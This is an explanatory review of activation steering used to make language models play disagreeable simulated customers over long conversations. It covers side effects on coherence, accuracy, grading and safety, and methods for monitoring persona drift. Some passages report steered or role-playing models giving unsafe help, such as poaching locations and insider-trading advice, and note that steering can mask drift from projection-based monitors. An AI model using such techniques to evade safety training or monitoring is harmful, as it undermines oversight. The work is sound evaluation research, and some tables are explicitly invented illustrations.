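Repeating the prompt is an easy way to keep the instruction close to the latest message. If it works as well as the vector, a tester does not need access to the model's activations. The random vector is a control, as in Kelkar and colleagues' tests.

The researchers should first choose coefficients that give similar trait and coherence scores in the opening turns. They could then measure the advantage in persistence as

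A = (Sₗₐₜₑ − Sₑₐᵣₗᵧ) − (Pₗₐₜₑ − Pₑₐᵣₗᵧ)

where S is the trait score with steering and P is the score with the prompt alone. If the steered customer falls from 80 to 70 while the prompted one falls from 80 to 40, the advantage is −10 − (−40) = 30 points. If the steered customer instead falls from 95 to 55, the advantage is zero. That customer is more disagreeable at every stage but softens just as much.

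In one version of the experiment, the agent should follow fixed scripts so that every customer gets the same treatment. In some scripts the agent would be kind and keep offering compromises, and in others it would be firm or rude. Another version should use a live agent, because a steered customer may stay disagreeable longer by making the agent less helpful. Judges should see individual messages in random order, without knowing which condition or stage of the conversation they came from.

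Measuring tone is not enough, so the researchers should also test decisions. *AgentPersonaBench* (2026) offers a useful template. It gives an agent a full character description with hundreds of background details, then sets an everyday task that never mentions the trait being tested. Tasks about a single trait are scored on whether the agent's actions held to the trait or violated it.

A tester could add such tasks at turns 5, 20, 40 and 60. To keep them from affecting the rest of the conversation, the tester would copy the conversation at each point, offer the customer a voucher in the copy, and continue the original without the offer. The share of customers who refuse at each point would show whether their stubbornness lasted.

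If steering does hold the trait better, switching the vector off at turn 30 in some conversations would help explain why. If the customer immediately became polite, the trait depended mostly on continued steering. If it stayed stubborn, its earlier replies were enough to maintain the character, and a tester could steer only the opening turns to expose the rest of the conversation to fewer side effects.

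## What does steering do to coherence, accuracy and safety?

Moderate steering often leaves a model's writing fluent, while steering that is much too strong reduces it to repetition. At strengths in between, the writing can be readable but contain invented names, false evidence or bad reasoning. Few researchers have measured these side effects for disagreeable traits, so most of the evidence comes from related traits and emotions such as anger.

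### Why a large push breaks the text

During training, each layer learns to process the activations that earlier layers normally produce. Adding a small vector keeps an activation close to that normal range, but adding a large one can move it well outside, where training has not prepared the later layers to respond sensibly.

A large push also drowns out the other information in the activation. Most current language models rescale the residual stream to a standard size before each layer reads it. If the vector is at right angles to the activation, rescaling multiplies the original content by

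1 / √(1 + r²)

where r is the length of the push divided by the length of the activation. A push 0.4 times as long as the activation leaves the original content at 93% of its usual strength. A push of equal length leaves 71%, and one four times as long leaves 24%. That content includes what the model needs to recall the order number, follow the agent's last message and finish its sentence. Each damaged token also becomes part of the text that the model is continuing, so errors can build on one another.

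Coherence depends on a steering vector's direction as well as its length. Banayeeanzade and colleagues scaled their emotion vectors to the same length and added them at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B with a coefficient of 0.55. Coherence was 4.0 out of 5 with vectors made from one source of text and 1.2 with vectors made from another, although both produced the intended emotion in about 70% of replies.

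The vectors that ruined the text when applied at every layer did little harm when applied at only two middle layers. With a coefficient of 3 at those two layers, coherence was 4.6, compared with 4.7 for the unsteered model. A coefficient of 5 lowered coherence to 3.9 but raised the share of replies showing the emotion from 50.3% to 74.5%. A coefficient that suits one vector or layer can therefore be far too strong for another.

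### Errors in readable text

Repetition is the easiest sign of excessive steering to spot when reading the replies. When Kelkar and colleagues steered Qwen 3 32B with the Pacifist vector at a coefficient of 500, it wrote "the truth that is the truth" over and over.

A multiple-choice score can hide this kind of collapse or even make it look like an improvement. In their sycophancy test, unsteered Qwen sided with the user 84% of the time. A broken model that always picked the same letter would do so half the time, which would look like a 34-point reduction in sycophancy, compared with 20.9 points for their best working vector.

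Other errors are harder to notice because the sentences still make sense. Banayeeanzade and colleagues asked an angry Llama model for Google's original name, in a question that wrongly said Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak founded the company. The model pointed out the mistake, but then gave one real founder's name as "Larry Mullen" and refused to name the other because he was "a total idiot". A joyful version of the model invented a 1996 Motorola phone when asked about the first smartphone.

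Steering can also produce reasons that don't match a model's decision, as large coefficients sometimes did in Sun and Zhang's economic games. Anger can override a model's judgement. When Banayeeanzade and colleagues asked whether it was wrong for a roommate to open a juice box while the speaker slept in another room, the angry model's answer described the act as wrong and infuriating. A simulated customer that treats everything the agent does as an offence would be easy to mistake for a successfully disagreeable one.

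Wu and Henriksson measured the effect on quality more systematically. They steered three models towards and away from seven traits, including impoliteness, while the models answered ten school questions in science and English. GPT-5.2 graded 100 answers per condition on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Largest loss when steering towards a trait | Conditions with a significant change |
|---|---|---|
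| Qwen3-4B | −0.420 (humorous) | 13 of 14 |
| gpt-oss-20b | −0.443 (evil) | 7 of 14 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.063 (hallucinating) | 0 of 14 |

Some losses are unsurprising, since a model steered to joke or make things up can be expected to write worse exam answers. But in Qwen3-4B, steering away from each of the seven traits also lowered answer quality, even when that meant steering toward "factual" or "serious". This suggests that changing the activations caused much of the loss, whatever the direction. The experiment did not include random vectors of the same length, which would have tested this directly.

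The failures included fabricated evidence, answers that contradicted themselves and planning notes that leaked into the text. They were worse on questions that left more room for interpretation. In Qwen3-4B, the average change in score was 0.261 for English questions and 0.070 for science questions. In Qwen3-32B, it was 0.105 for English and 0.010 for science.

A steered customer may likewise state a short fact such as a delivery date correctly but argue badly for a refund, perhaps by inventing a promise the agent never made. The larger Qwen isn't necessarily safer to steer. Wu and Henriksson used the same coefficient with raw vectors in every model, so the steering may have been relatively weaker in the larger one.

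### Does a disagreeable model start denying facts?

A vector that makes a model disagree more could make it reject true statements along with false ones. Kelkar and colleagues tested this by giving Qwen eight true claims and eight false ones, such as "water is a chemical element". An AI reviewer, OpenAI's Astra, judged whether each reply contained the correct fact.

| Vector | Correct | Unresolved |
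|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 0 |
| Sycophancy, subtracted | 16 | 0 |
| Skeptic, added | 16 | 0 |
| Judge, added | 16 | 0 |
| Devil's Advocate, added | 13 | 3 |

Skeptic and Judge therefore reduced agreement with users' opinions without making Qwen deny these facts. With Devil's Advocate, Qwen didn't clearly deny any of them either, but three replies left the answer uncertain, or four on a stricter reading of one sarcastic reply.

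Sixteen claims are too few to rule out a modest accuracy problem. Only the eight true ones test whether the model denies the truth, and a perfect score on eight is statistically compatible with an error rate of up to about 31%. The claims also concerned well-known facts, which a model is more likely to stick to than a detail it has just read in a returns policy.

The grading also has weaknesses. The only reviewer could see which vector had produced each reply, and 99 of the 144 saved replies across all conditions had reached a 500-character limit, so the reviewer would have missed any later errors. A reply could also count as correct even if it misleadingly agreed with a false claim or made a mistake about something else.

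Still, the review was better than the original keyword count, which gave the sycophancy vector only 9 out of 16. The keyword count marked one reply as hedging even though the reply explicitly agreed that 2 + 2 = 4, and it marked correct chemistry answers as refusals because they contained the phrase "As an AI".

For a simulated customer, a tester could measure reflexive disagreement by having the agent make both true and false statements about the order or the shop's policy. The difference in rejection rates is

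D = share of false statements rejected − share of true statements rejected

Suppose an unsteered customer rejects 40% of the false statements and 5% of the true ones, so D is 35 points. If a steered customer rejects 90% and 80%, D falls to 10 points. The steered customer catches more of the agent's mistakes, but mostly because it rejects most statements, true or false.

Steering a model toward anger doesn't seem to make it better at catching mistakes. In tests by Banayeeanzade and colleagues, Llama steered toward either anger or joy was less likely than the unsteered model to correct false information in a question. Part of that drop may come from the scoring, because the judge models had trouble with emotional text. One judge marked a joyful reply as endorsing a stereotype about crime in Berlin, although the researchers thought the reply identified the stereotype as a misconception.

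### Harsher and softer graders

Steering can also change how a model grades answers. Wu and Henriksson used steered models to grade 4,500 answers written by steered and unsteered models. Graders steered towards evil or impoliteness gave lower marks, and graders steered towards goodness or optimism gave higher ones.

In the two Qwen models, the average shifts were at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. In gpt-oss-20b, subtracting the evil vector raised the average mark by 0.233, from 0.525 without steering.

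The average shift can be small even when the shift on one kind of question is large. In Qwen3-4B, the gap between the harshest and most lenient steered graders was 0.338 for an essay on censorship but 0.021 for a question about cell membranes.

This matters if a tester asks the simulated customer to rate the agent at the end of a conversation. An impolite customer may give a low rating because of the vector rather than the service. A separate, unsteered judge avoids this problem. If the customer's rating is important, the tester could have both steered and unsteered versions rate the same conversations and correct for the difference. Each kind of complaint would need its own correction, because the shift varied so much between questions. Wu and Henriksson recommend a similar check for graders, using answers that people have already marked.

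### Exam scores under steering

Feng and colleagues report the most reassuring capability results. They tested their turn-by-turn system, PERSONA-FLOW, on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. Steering changed MMLU accuracy by no more than one percentage point in any of the three models. TruthfulQA accuracy rose from 63% to 66% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 52% to 54% in a smaller Qwen model, and stayed at 53% in Llama 3.1 8B.

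However, PERSONA-FLOW set its own coefficients, and on MMLU they were near zero. Since it doesn't apply coefficients of 0.5 or less, it probably answered many of the questions with no steering at all. On TruthfulQA, it increased dependability, a trait that should help with accuracy. The results show that PERSONA-FLOW can reduce steering when a question doesn't call for much personality, but they provide very little evidence about a simulated customer whose impatience vector stays on for every token.

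By default, the system also scales each trait vector to length 1 before applying the coefficient, so a coefficient of 2 could steer the model much more weakly than it did in the researchers' tests with raw vectors.

In *Personality as a Probe for LLM Evaluation*, Handa, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran a harsher test with the steering left on. They used steering, fine-tuning and prompting to raise each Big Five trait in Gemma 2 2B, then measured the change in MMLU accuracy. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

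| Trait raised | Steering | Fine-tuning | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | −14 | 0 | −6 |
| Agreeableness | −45 | −13 | −7 |
| Neuroticism | −25 | −15 | −8 |
| Openness | −3 | −9 | −7 |
| Conscientiousness | −43 | +1 | −7 |

Steering reduced accuracy more than the other methods did for four of the five traits. For agreeableness, it reduced accuracy more than prompting did but increased the trait slightly less.

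The steered Gemma's score fell 45 points, probably because the model stopped giving usable answers to many questions, which suggests that the steering was too strong. Lost knowledge alone would not explain so large a fall. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so a model would have to start at 70% or more, about what the much larger Qwen2.5-7B scored in the tests by Feng and colleagues, to lose 45 points and still do no worse than guessing.

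The damage wasn't proportional to the strength of the trait either. Steering raised extraversion more than any other trait, but accuracy fell much further when steering for conscientiousness. Steering can therefore produce a strong personality without a large loss of ability, though an unsuitable vector or coefficient can still cause such a loss.

Handa and colleagues ran each test once, on part of the benchmark, and reported no steering results for their larger model, Llama 3 8B. They also steered towards high agreeableness, so the 45-point loss doesn't measure the effect of a disagreeable vector.

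### Harmful requests and abusive language

Feng and colleagues measured safety with AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. They steered Qwen2.5-7B with each of their ten trait vectors at a coefficient of 1 and recorded the share of requests that led to an unsafe reply. The table shows the results for seven of the ten vectors.

| Vector added | Unsafe replies |
|---|---|
| None | 25.3% |
| Inventive | 29.8% |
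| Careless | 29.1% |
| Outgoing | 26.5% |
| Self-interested | 25.9% |
| Compassionate | 24.1% |
| Nervous | 21.1% |
| Consistent (preferring routine) | 20.5% |

Steering toward self-interest changed the rate by only 0.6 points. Feng and colleagues take this as evidence that safety training blocked both the trait and the harm it might cause. But the steered model scored only 12.6 out of 100 for self-interest, so the vector mostly failed to produce the trait, and the test doesn't show how a selfish model would behave. A selfish or hostile model might be more willing to help with harmful requests, or less willing to help with any request.

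They also argue that the traits that respond most to steering do the most harm. Carelessness fits that pattern, but nervousness also responded strongly and made the model safer. Across all ten traits, the correlation between the rise in the trait and the rise in unsafe replies is about 0.4, which is weak evidence from so few traits. The published rates have no margins of error, so the smallest differences may be noise.

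Banayeeanzade and colleagues used TrustLLM, a broader set of tests covering truthfulness, safety, fairness, privacy and ethics. Their angry version of Llama is probably the closest match to a disagreeable customer. Anger made its language more toxic but made the model slightly better at protecting private information, perhaps because it gave shorter replies and refused more often.

Joy weakened safety more than anger did. When a user asked where to find protected species and openly gave poaching as the reason, the joyful model cheerfully listed several habitats, while the angry and unsteered models refused. A model with a pleasant manner can therefore be more likely to help with harmful requests. Although the angry model refused this request, it was easier to trick into unsafe replies than the unsteered model.

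The toxicity test used only prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. In one example, a request for help creating a false identity, the angry reply scored 0.91 for toxicity and the unsteered reply scored 0.41. The test doesn't show how often an angry model would insult someone during an ordinary complaint. A tester needs to count that directly, especially if the steered character will talk to people rather than software, for example as a debate partner.

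Steering Llama towards higher agreeableness made it more likely to agree with stereotypes, which makes sense if agreeableness includes going along with the user's suggestions. This doesn't mean that lowering agreeableness would make the model fairer. In tests by Handa and colleagues, steering Gemma towards high agreeableness moved a measure of social bias 29.7 points in the anti-stereotypical direction, compared with 0.3 for prompting.

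That result may be another sign of broken output. Steering towards neuroticism produced the same 29.7-point change, which could happen if both models had stopped giving meaningful answers and their bias scores had fallen to the same level.

### Changes in traits that nobody meant to steer

A trait vector often overlaps with vectors for other traits. Feng and colleagues found a cosine similarity of 0.60 between their nervous and careless vectors, so adding the nervous vector also moves the activation partly towards carelessness. They steered Qwen with the nervous vector alone and scored both traits out of 100.

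| Coefficient for the nervous vector | Nervous | Careless |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 6.6 | 1.9 |
| 0 | 13.0 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 45.6 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 96.8 | 18.2 |

At a steering coefficient of 2, nervousness rose by 83.8 points and carelessness by 15.4, or 18% as much. This spillover was much smaller than the 0.60 similarity between the two vectors might suggest, so the angle between vectors helps identify which traits to check for side effects but doesn't predict the size of those effects.

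Even a modest rise in carelessness can matter in a simulated customer. A tester who adds the nervous vector to make a customer more irritable might get one who also misreads the order number. The agent would then fail because it received bad information rather than because it handled an irritable person badly.

Spillover from several vectors may be additive. From a starting carelessness score of 2.8, the nervous vector alone added 7.7 points and the inventive vector alone added 0.7. Applying both gave a score of 11.2, exactly the starting score plus the two increases. This was one combination at low coefficients, so the effects may not add up this way at higher ones.

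Agreeableness and extraversion barely interfered with each other. With the outgoing vector held at a coefficient of 1, changing the compassion coefficient from −1 to 2 moved extraversion by less than 2 points at each of the five layers tested. Conscientiousness is a bigger concern when a model plays a disagreeable customer, because Blas and colleagues found that it tended to rise and fall with agreeableness in most of the models they tested.

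A tester can remove the overlap between two vectors with the subtraction described earlier for stubbornness and rudeness. With a cosine similarity of 0.60, this leaves the nervous vector at 80% of its original length, so the tester would need to choose its coefficient again. But the overlap might be realistic, because some anxious people do become careless, so whether to remove it depends on the customer the test is meant to represent.

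### How to set a coefficient

The tester should set aside a single set of conversations before trying any coefficients and use it only for the final scores. Kelkar and colleagues held out test questions within each split of their data, but they combined the coefficient choices from several splits, so 18 to 22 of the 150 test questions in each final run had also been used to choose a coefficient in another split.

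The tester also needs a minimum standard for coherence. The rule that Kelkar and colleagues used to choose coefficients did not check for broken text, which is how the Pacifist vector ended up with a coefficient of 500. Banayeeanzade and colleagues rejected any method with an average fluency below 4 out of 5, but an average can hide a few very bad replies. If 95 of 100 replies score 5 and the other five score 1, the average is still 4.8. If those five are unusable, about 64% of 20-turn conversations would contain at least one unusable reply, assuming that failures are independent. It is safer to also limit the share of unusable replies, including those with repeated phrases, switches into another language, or wrong names or order numbers.

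The tester should also try several random vectors of the same length as the trait vector, added at the same layer and tokens. If they make the customer refuse as many vouchers, the trait vector's direction isn't causing the refusals. The comparison also helps explain side effects. If the trait vector causes many factual errors and the random vectors cause few, a smaller coefficient may help, but a better vector might help more.

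The following invented results show how these checks could work together for a stubborn customer.

| Coefficient | Refuses the voucher | Same, with random vectors | Accepts true statements | Unusable replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 95% | 0% |
| 1 | 55% | 31% | 94% | 0% |
| 2 | 75% | 35% | 90% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 81% | 52% | 62% | 6% |

A coefficient of 3 produces the most refusals, but random vectors also produce much of the increase, and the simulated customer rejects many true statements. A coefficient of 2 is better. If real customers refuse about 55% of the time, a coefficient of 1 is better still, because the aim is a realistic customer and weaker steering carries less risk.

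The tester should run these checks on full conversations, because nearly all the accuracy and safety tests above used single replies. A coefficient that passes those tests could still cause problems by the twentieth turn, when the model's context contains many of its own steered replies.

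## How can one tell whether the trait is still holding?

The best evidence that a stubborn character is still stubborn is that it keeps refusing offers it refused before. But such decisions are infrequent, so a tester also needs measurements between them. The main options are to project the model's activations onto a trait vector, have a judge model score each reply, or ask the character fixed questions in a copy of the conversation. Any of these measurements can stay steady while the character starts accepting offers it used to refuse.

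| Reading | How often it is available | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Projection onto the trait vector | Every token | Softening in a steered model, because the steering itself raises the projection |
| Judge model's score | Every reply | A customer who stays rude but takes the voucher |
| Fixed questions in a copy | Whenever the tester makes a copy | A character that calls itself stubborn but no longer acts that way |
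| Choices, such as concessions | Only when there is something to decide | Softening between decisions, and whether a concession was justified |

### Reading a character from its activations

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, used projections to detect when Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B stopped behaving like ordinary assistants. Their procedure had four steps:

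1. They listed 275 roles, including reviewer, trickster and ghost. Each model answered 240 questions under five different prompts per role, and also answered them as its usual self.
2. A judge model identified the replies that played the role. The researchers averaged the activations over those replies to get a vector for each role.
3. They subtracted the average role vector from the average activation of the ordinary assistant. The resulting direction, which runs from playing a character to being the default assistant, is the Assistant Axis.
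4. In new conversations, they averaged the activations over each of the model's turns and projected the result onto the axis.

For a turn with n tokens, the reading is

ρ = (1/n) Σ hᵢ · u

where hᵢ is the activation for token i and u is the axis scaled to length 1.

The researchers ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas, with another model playing the user. Projections stayed in the assistant's normal range when the user wanted help with coding or writing, but fell much further in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. All three models showed this pattern, whichever of three other models played the user.

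If a disagreeable character fades into the ordinary assistant, its projection should rise instead. One case study shows this. The first message told Qwen to play an information broker who arranges insider trading, and the projection began far from the assistant's range. Questions about the broker's background moved it further away, while requests for explanations brought it back. Once the projection returned to the normal range, Qwen refused to help with a fake passport in half of its attempts, although it had consistently answered earlier unethical questions.

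However, the axis doesn't measure agreeableness. Evaluators and examiners, who can be severe critics, are among the roles most like the assistant in Qwen, and an angel is about as far from the assistant as a demon. The axis can show that a character is still unlike the assistant, but not that it is still disagreeable. The distance-to-default measure for the sarcastic consultants has the same limitation. A vector for the trait itself is more informative.

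Some assistant-like activity is normal even when a character is holding. *Many Are My Names* (2026) examined internal features that produce typical assistant traits. On average, such a feature was active in 82% of ordinary assistant samples and 57% of role-play samples.

The reading also depends heavily on what the other speaker has just said. Lu and colleagues predicted much of the variation in projections from the user's latest message alone (R² of 0.53 to 0.77), but little of the change since the model's previous reply (R² of 0.10). So a mild reading after an apology may be a passing reaction to the apology. To compare turn 5 with turn 15 fairly, a tester could copy the conversation at both points and send the same message to each copy.

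The tester should average the projection only over the character's own words. In a small experiment with Qwen 3 32B, *Where is the Mind?* (2026) found that the projection on the user's messages hardly depended on which persona the model was playing, and seemed to reflect the user. Averaging over a whole complaint conversation, for example, would mix the customer's impatience with the agent's courtesy.

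### Activation capping pulls towards the assistant

Lu and colleagues also used the projection to correct the model. Their method, activation capping, leaves an activation alone if its projection is above a threshold τ, and otherwise raises the projection to τ:

h' = h − u × min(h · u − τ, 0)

Suppose τ is 5. An activation with a projection of 7 doesn't change, because min(2, 0) is 0. If the projection is 3, capping adds 2u and brings it up to 5.

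The researchers set τ at the 25th percentile of the projections in their recorded replies, which was close to the ordinary assistant's average. They capped eight neighbouring layers in Qwen and 16 in Llama because they found that a useful effect required several layers.

Capping cut the rate of harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts that use a persona to draw them out. It did not lower the models' scores on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. The researchers appear to have chosen the settings using these same tests, so the result may be slightly optimistic. When they replayed a conversation in which Qwen had encouraged a user's delusions, the capped model responded more cautiously and didn't reinforce the delusions.

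Capping works against a disagreeable persona. The traits closest to Llama's default assistant include patient, diplomatic and generous, and the furthest include petty, sarcastic and flippant. When Lu and colleagues steered a pretrained version of Gemma towards the assistant, it became less likely to describe itself as impatient or stubborn. Capping a model that is playing a disagreeable customer would probably make it start thanking the agent sooner.

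Replacing "min" with "max" in the formula turns the floor into a ceiling, which would stop a character from becoming too much like the assistant. But a character can differ from the assistant in many ways. Llama and Gemma became mystical and theatrical when steered far from the assistant end, which would not suit a dispute about a parcel.

### Could a floor on the trait work instead?

A floor on a trait vector seems more suitable. If u is a bluntness vector scaled to length 1, the rule would be

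h' = h + max(τ − h · u, 0) × u

Unlike a constant vector, a floor would add nothing while the customer was blunt enough and would push harder as its replies became milder.

No one appears to have published a test of this for a disagreeable trait. In the closest work, *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) told Llama-3.3-70B to be dismissive towards people in distress, then steered it back towards compassion. One of their methods changes a token's projection only if it is on the dismissive side of a boundary, moving it to a set value on the compassionate side.

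In 40 ten-turn conversations, both this selective method and a constant vector restored compassion. Coherence held steady with the selective method, but with the constant vector it declined over the ten turns and the model repeated itself more.

Steering therefore overcame a contrary written instruction for ten turns, which is encouraging. But it pushed the model towards compassion, which helpfulness tuning already favours. A bluntness floor would have to push against that training, which can have little effect, as Feng and colleagues' self-interest vector shows.

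A floor can also interfere with text unrelated to the trait. When Herbster and colleagues used the selective method for honesty in Llama, activations from unrelated tasks fell near or below the boundary, and the model's capability scores dropped. Most words in a complaint, such as those giving the order number, are neither blunt nor polite, so a high bluntness floor might change the activations at nearly all of them.

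A tester could set a floor by adapting the method in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), which compares activations from two kinds of output and places the threshold midway between the tails of the two distributions. The paper's floor keeps activations close to a direction for coherent English, even when another vector is steering the model. A tester could similarly try using one vector to keep the customer blunt and a floor to keep its sentences coherent.

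### Why a steered model needs another reading

Steering raises the projection by a fixed amount, as in the earlier bluntness example, so it can hide softening from an alarm. Suppose a customer's projection would fall from 4 to 1 without steering, and steering adds 5. The tester sees a fall from 9 to 6, and an alarm set at 3, based on unsteered customers, never goes off. With a floor, the corrected reading can't fall below τ.

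In *CONTEXTECHO*, a benchmark for persona drift in long coding sessions, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's projection can suggest that steering has worked even when its behaviour hasn't recovered. They steered Qwen 3 32B back along the Assistant Axis after a long session had changed its manner. As they increased the steering coefficient, the projection returned towards the assistant's range, but a judge's score for assistant-like behaviour fell by 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 3. They tested only four coefficients, including zero, and didn't check fluency, so steering too strongly might explain the fall.

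The projection can be high even when the text is broken. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B over 20 turns and measured the share of replies that were fluent and expressed an assigned concept. With an ordinary added vector, the share fell from 36% to 10% as the model got stuck repeating itself. A tester who logged only the projection onto that vector could have missed the collapse. With a system prompt, the share fell from 91% to 71%, and the paper's own steering method overtook prompting by turn 20. The test covered five concepts rather than dispositions, so it doesn't settle whether steering holds a disagreeable trait better than prompting does.

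The simplest remedy is to run the finished transcript through the model with steering off and read the projections. The vector can then affect the reading only through the words it led the model to write. If only one layer is steered, the tester can get the same reading during the conversation from that layer's activation just before the vector is added, because steering doesn't affect the layers below.

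Reading from a later layer is less reliable, because the residual stream carries the added vector forward unless other layers cancel it. A separate trait vector, made from different examples, helps only if it barely overlaps with the steering vector. If their cosine similarity is 0.3, adding a steering vector of length 5 still raises the projection onto the separate vector by 1.5 at the steered layer. Even a projection unaffected by the added vector only indicates how closely the text resembles the trait examples, so the tester also needs to examine what the character does.

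### Asking the character questions

Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, a system for simulating conversations between a client and an adviser, track a persona with fixed questions about its concerns, emotions and motivation. The client answers them before the conversation and again at intervals. The researchers convert each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then calculate

drift = 1 − cos(E₀, Eₜ)

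where E₀ represents the first answer and Eₜ the answer at turn t. Identical answers give a drift of 0.

SPASM used this measure to test a simple change in how a model sees the conversation history. Chat software usually labels messages "user" and "assistant", which can confuse a model about which speaker it is playing. SPASM instead labels them "self" and "partner" from each model's point of view. The table shows how much this reduced drift over conversations of up to 20 messages.

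| Model playing both parts | Concerns | Emotion | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.024 | 0.042 | 0.031 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.036 | 0.031 | 0.006 (not significant) |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.008 |

The new labels more clearly affected echoing, where a character starts to talk as if it were its partner. Human annotators found echoing in 82% of the conversations between two copies of GPT-4o-mini with the usual history, but found none in any pairing with the new labels. A simulated customer who starts offering to help the agent may therefore have confused the roles rather than become more agreeable, and relabelling the history may fix it.

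The drift measure captures the size of a change but not its direction, so a customer who goes from annoyed to furious could score the same as one who goes from annoyed to content. A judge model also needs to score the answers for the trait. The questions should be about the trait too. Luo and Laban's personas include levels of politeness and assertiveness, but their drift questions don't cover either.

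Ding and colleagues ask their questions in a disposable copy of the conversation, so the answers can't influence the original. They collected 57 long sessions of real work, mostly software development, and wrote 25 questions, such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?". For each point in a session, they compare the model's answer with its answer after meaningless text of the same length. A judge scores both answers from 0 to 3 for how much they sound like the trained assistant, and drift is the difference between the two scores.

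In the main test, 23 models read the same session and answered five questions about coding. Seventeen sounded less like the assistant by at least 0.3 points, often because they stated personal preferences instead of disclaiming them. A model playing a disagreeable customer drifts the opposite way when it softens, towards the default assistant. A Claude model had also written the assistant's side of the session, so the other models may have been picking up its style. The benchmark is therefore more useful here for its method than as evidence about disagreeable characters.

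Drift scores can easily mislead because they depend on which model does the judging. Ding and colleagues measured Claude Sonnet 5's average drift across all 57 sessions as +0.17 with one judge model and −0.12 with another. The judges agreed better on which models drifted more, so comparisons between conditions are safer than absolute scores.

Small samples caused trouble too. With one answer to each of five questions, two judges put Claude Haiku 4.5's drift at +0.80 and −0.20. With 25 answers to each question, they gave +0.90 and +0.82. (Cut-off output from the second judge had contributed to the original disagreement.)

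The wording of a question can also change the answer. Ding and colleagues normally begin by asking the model to set the coding task aside. In a test on Claude Sonnet 4.5, this introduction lowered the assistant score by 0.26. A similar introduction might lead a simulated customer's model to drop the character. The agent could more safely ask a question that fits the conversation, such as "What would it take to resolve this today?"

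### Monitoring a 20-turn negotiation

Suppose a model plays a stubborn buyer who wants 100 office chairs. The seller opens at $120 a chair and the buyer at $80, and the buyer's instructions allow it to pay up to $100. (All the results in this example are invented.)

Before the negotiation, the tester should write down what ought to persuade this buyer, such as a longer warranty, and what ought not to, such as compliments or repeated requests. Deciding afterwards makes it too easy to excuse any concession.

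| When | What to log |
|---|---|
| Before turn 1 | Answers to the fixed questions; normal range of judge scores and projections |
| Every turn | Buyer's latest offer and any other concession, with the reason given; judge score; projection with steering off; repeated phrases and wrong facts |
| Turns 5, 10, 15 and 20, in a copy | Answers to the same questions; response to a fixed test offer of $95 a chair |

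The normal range should come from the opening replies in about 25 other negotiations. The first few turns of the monitored conversation are a poor baseline because drift can begin early. In Ding and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 drifted by 0.68 points after one step of a coding session.

Any change in price or terms should trigger a check at once, since the buyer may concede while still sounding tough. For judge scores and projections, the alarm should ignore a single mild reply but respond to a lasting change. A running average does this. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, use one to decide which tokens to steer within a single reply, and the same formula works across turns:

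aₜ = (1 − β)aₜ₋₁ + βeₜ

Here eₜ is how many standard deviations the reading is below normal, and β sets how quickly the average responds. The table uses β = 0.3, with an alarm when the average goes above 1.

| Pattern | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One very mild reply (e = 2, 0, 0, 0) | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Lasting change (e = 1.5 every turn) | 0.45 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 1.14 |

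The single mild reply never sets off the alarm, while the lasting change does on its fourth turn. A person should read the replies behind each alarm, because judge models raise false ones. In Luo and Laban's relabelled conversations, a judge model flagged echoing in 3% to 24% of cases, depending on the pair of models, although human annotators found none.

Suppose at turn 14 the seller warmly praises the buyer and adds a five-year warranty, and the buyer raises its offer from $85 to $95. To find out why, the tester copies the conversation up to the buyer's reply, writes four versions of the seller's message, and runs each 25 times. The last two columns show how often the buyer offers at least $95 in two possible outcomes.

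| Seller's message | If the warranty persuaded it | If the warmth softened it |
|---|---|---|
| Warm, with warranty | 80% | 80% |
| Plain, with warranty | 76% | 32% |
| Warm, without warranty | 12% | 72% |
| Plain, without warranty | 8% | 20% |

In the first outcome, the buyer moves for a reason on the tester's list, so it is still in character. In the second, it moves mostly because the seller is nice. With 25 runs per version, a difference of less than about 28 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

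The earlier turns might also have worn the buyer down. Comparing these four versions can't show this, because they share the same history. To check, the tester can give a fresh copy of the buyer a neutral summary of every fact and offer so far, followed by the plain message with the warranty. If 72% of fresh copies offer $95, compared with 76% in the original conversation, the history made little difference. If only 20% do, the buyer probably softened during the negotiation.

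If the trait has softened, the tester can repeat the persona instruction in another copy of the conversation before trying a larger steering coefficient. When Ding and colleagues gave their instruction before a coding session and again just before the question, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 2.99 out of 3 for assistant-like manner, compared with 1.54 without the reminders. Those reminders returned the model to a manner it was trained to have, so they may work less well for a model playing a stubborn buyer.
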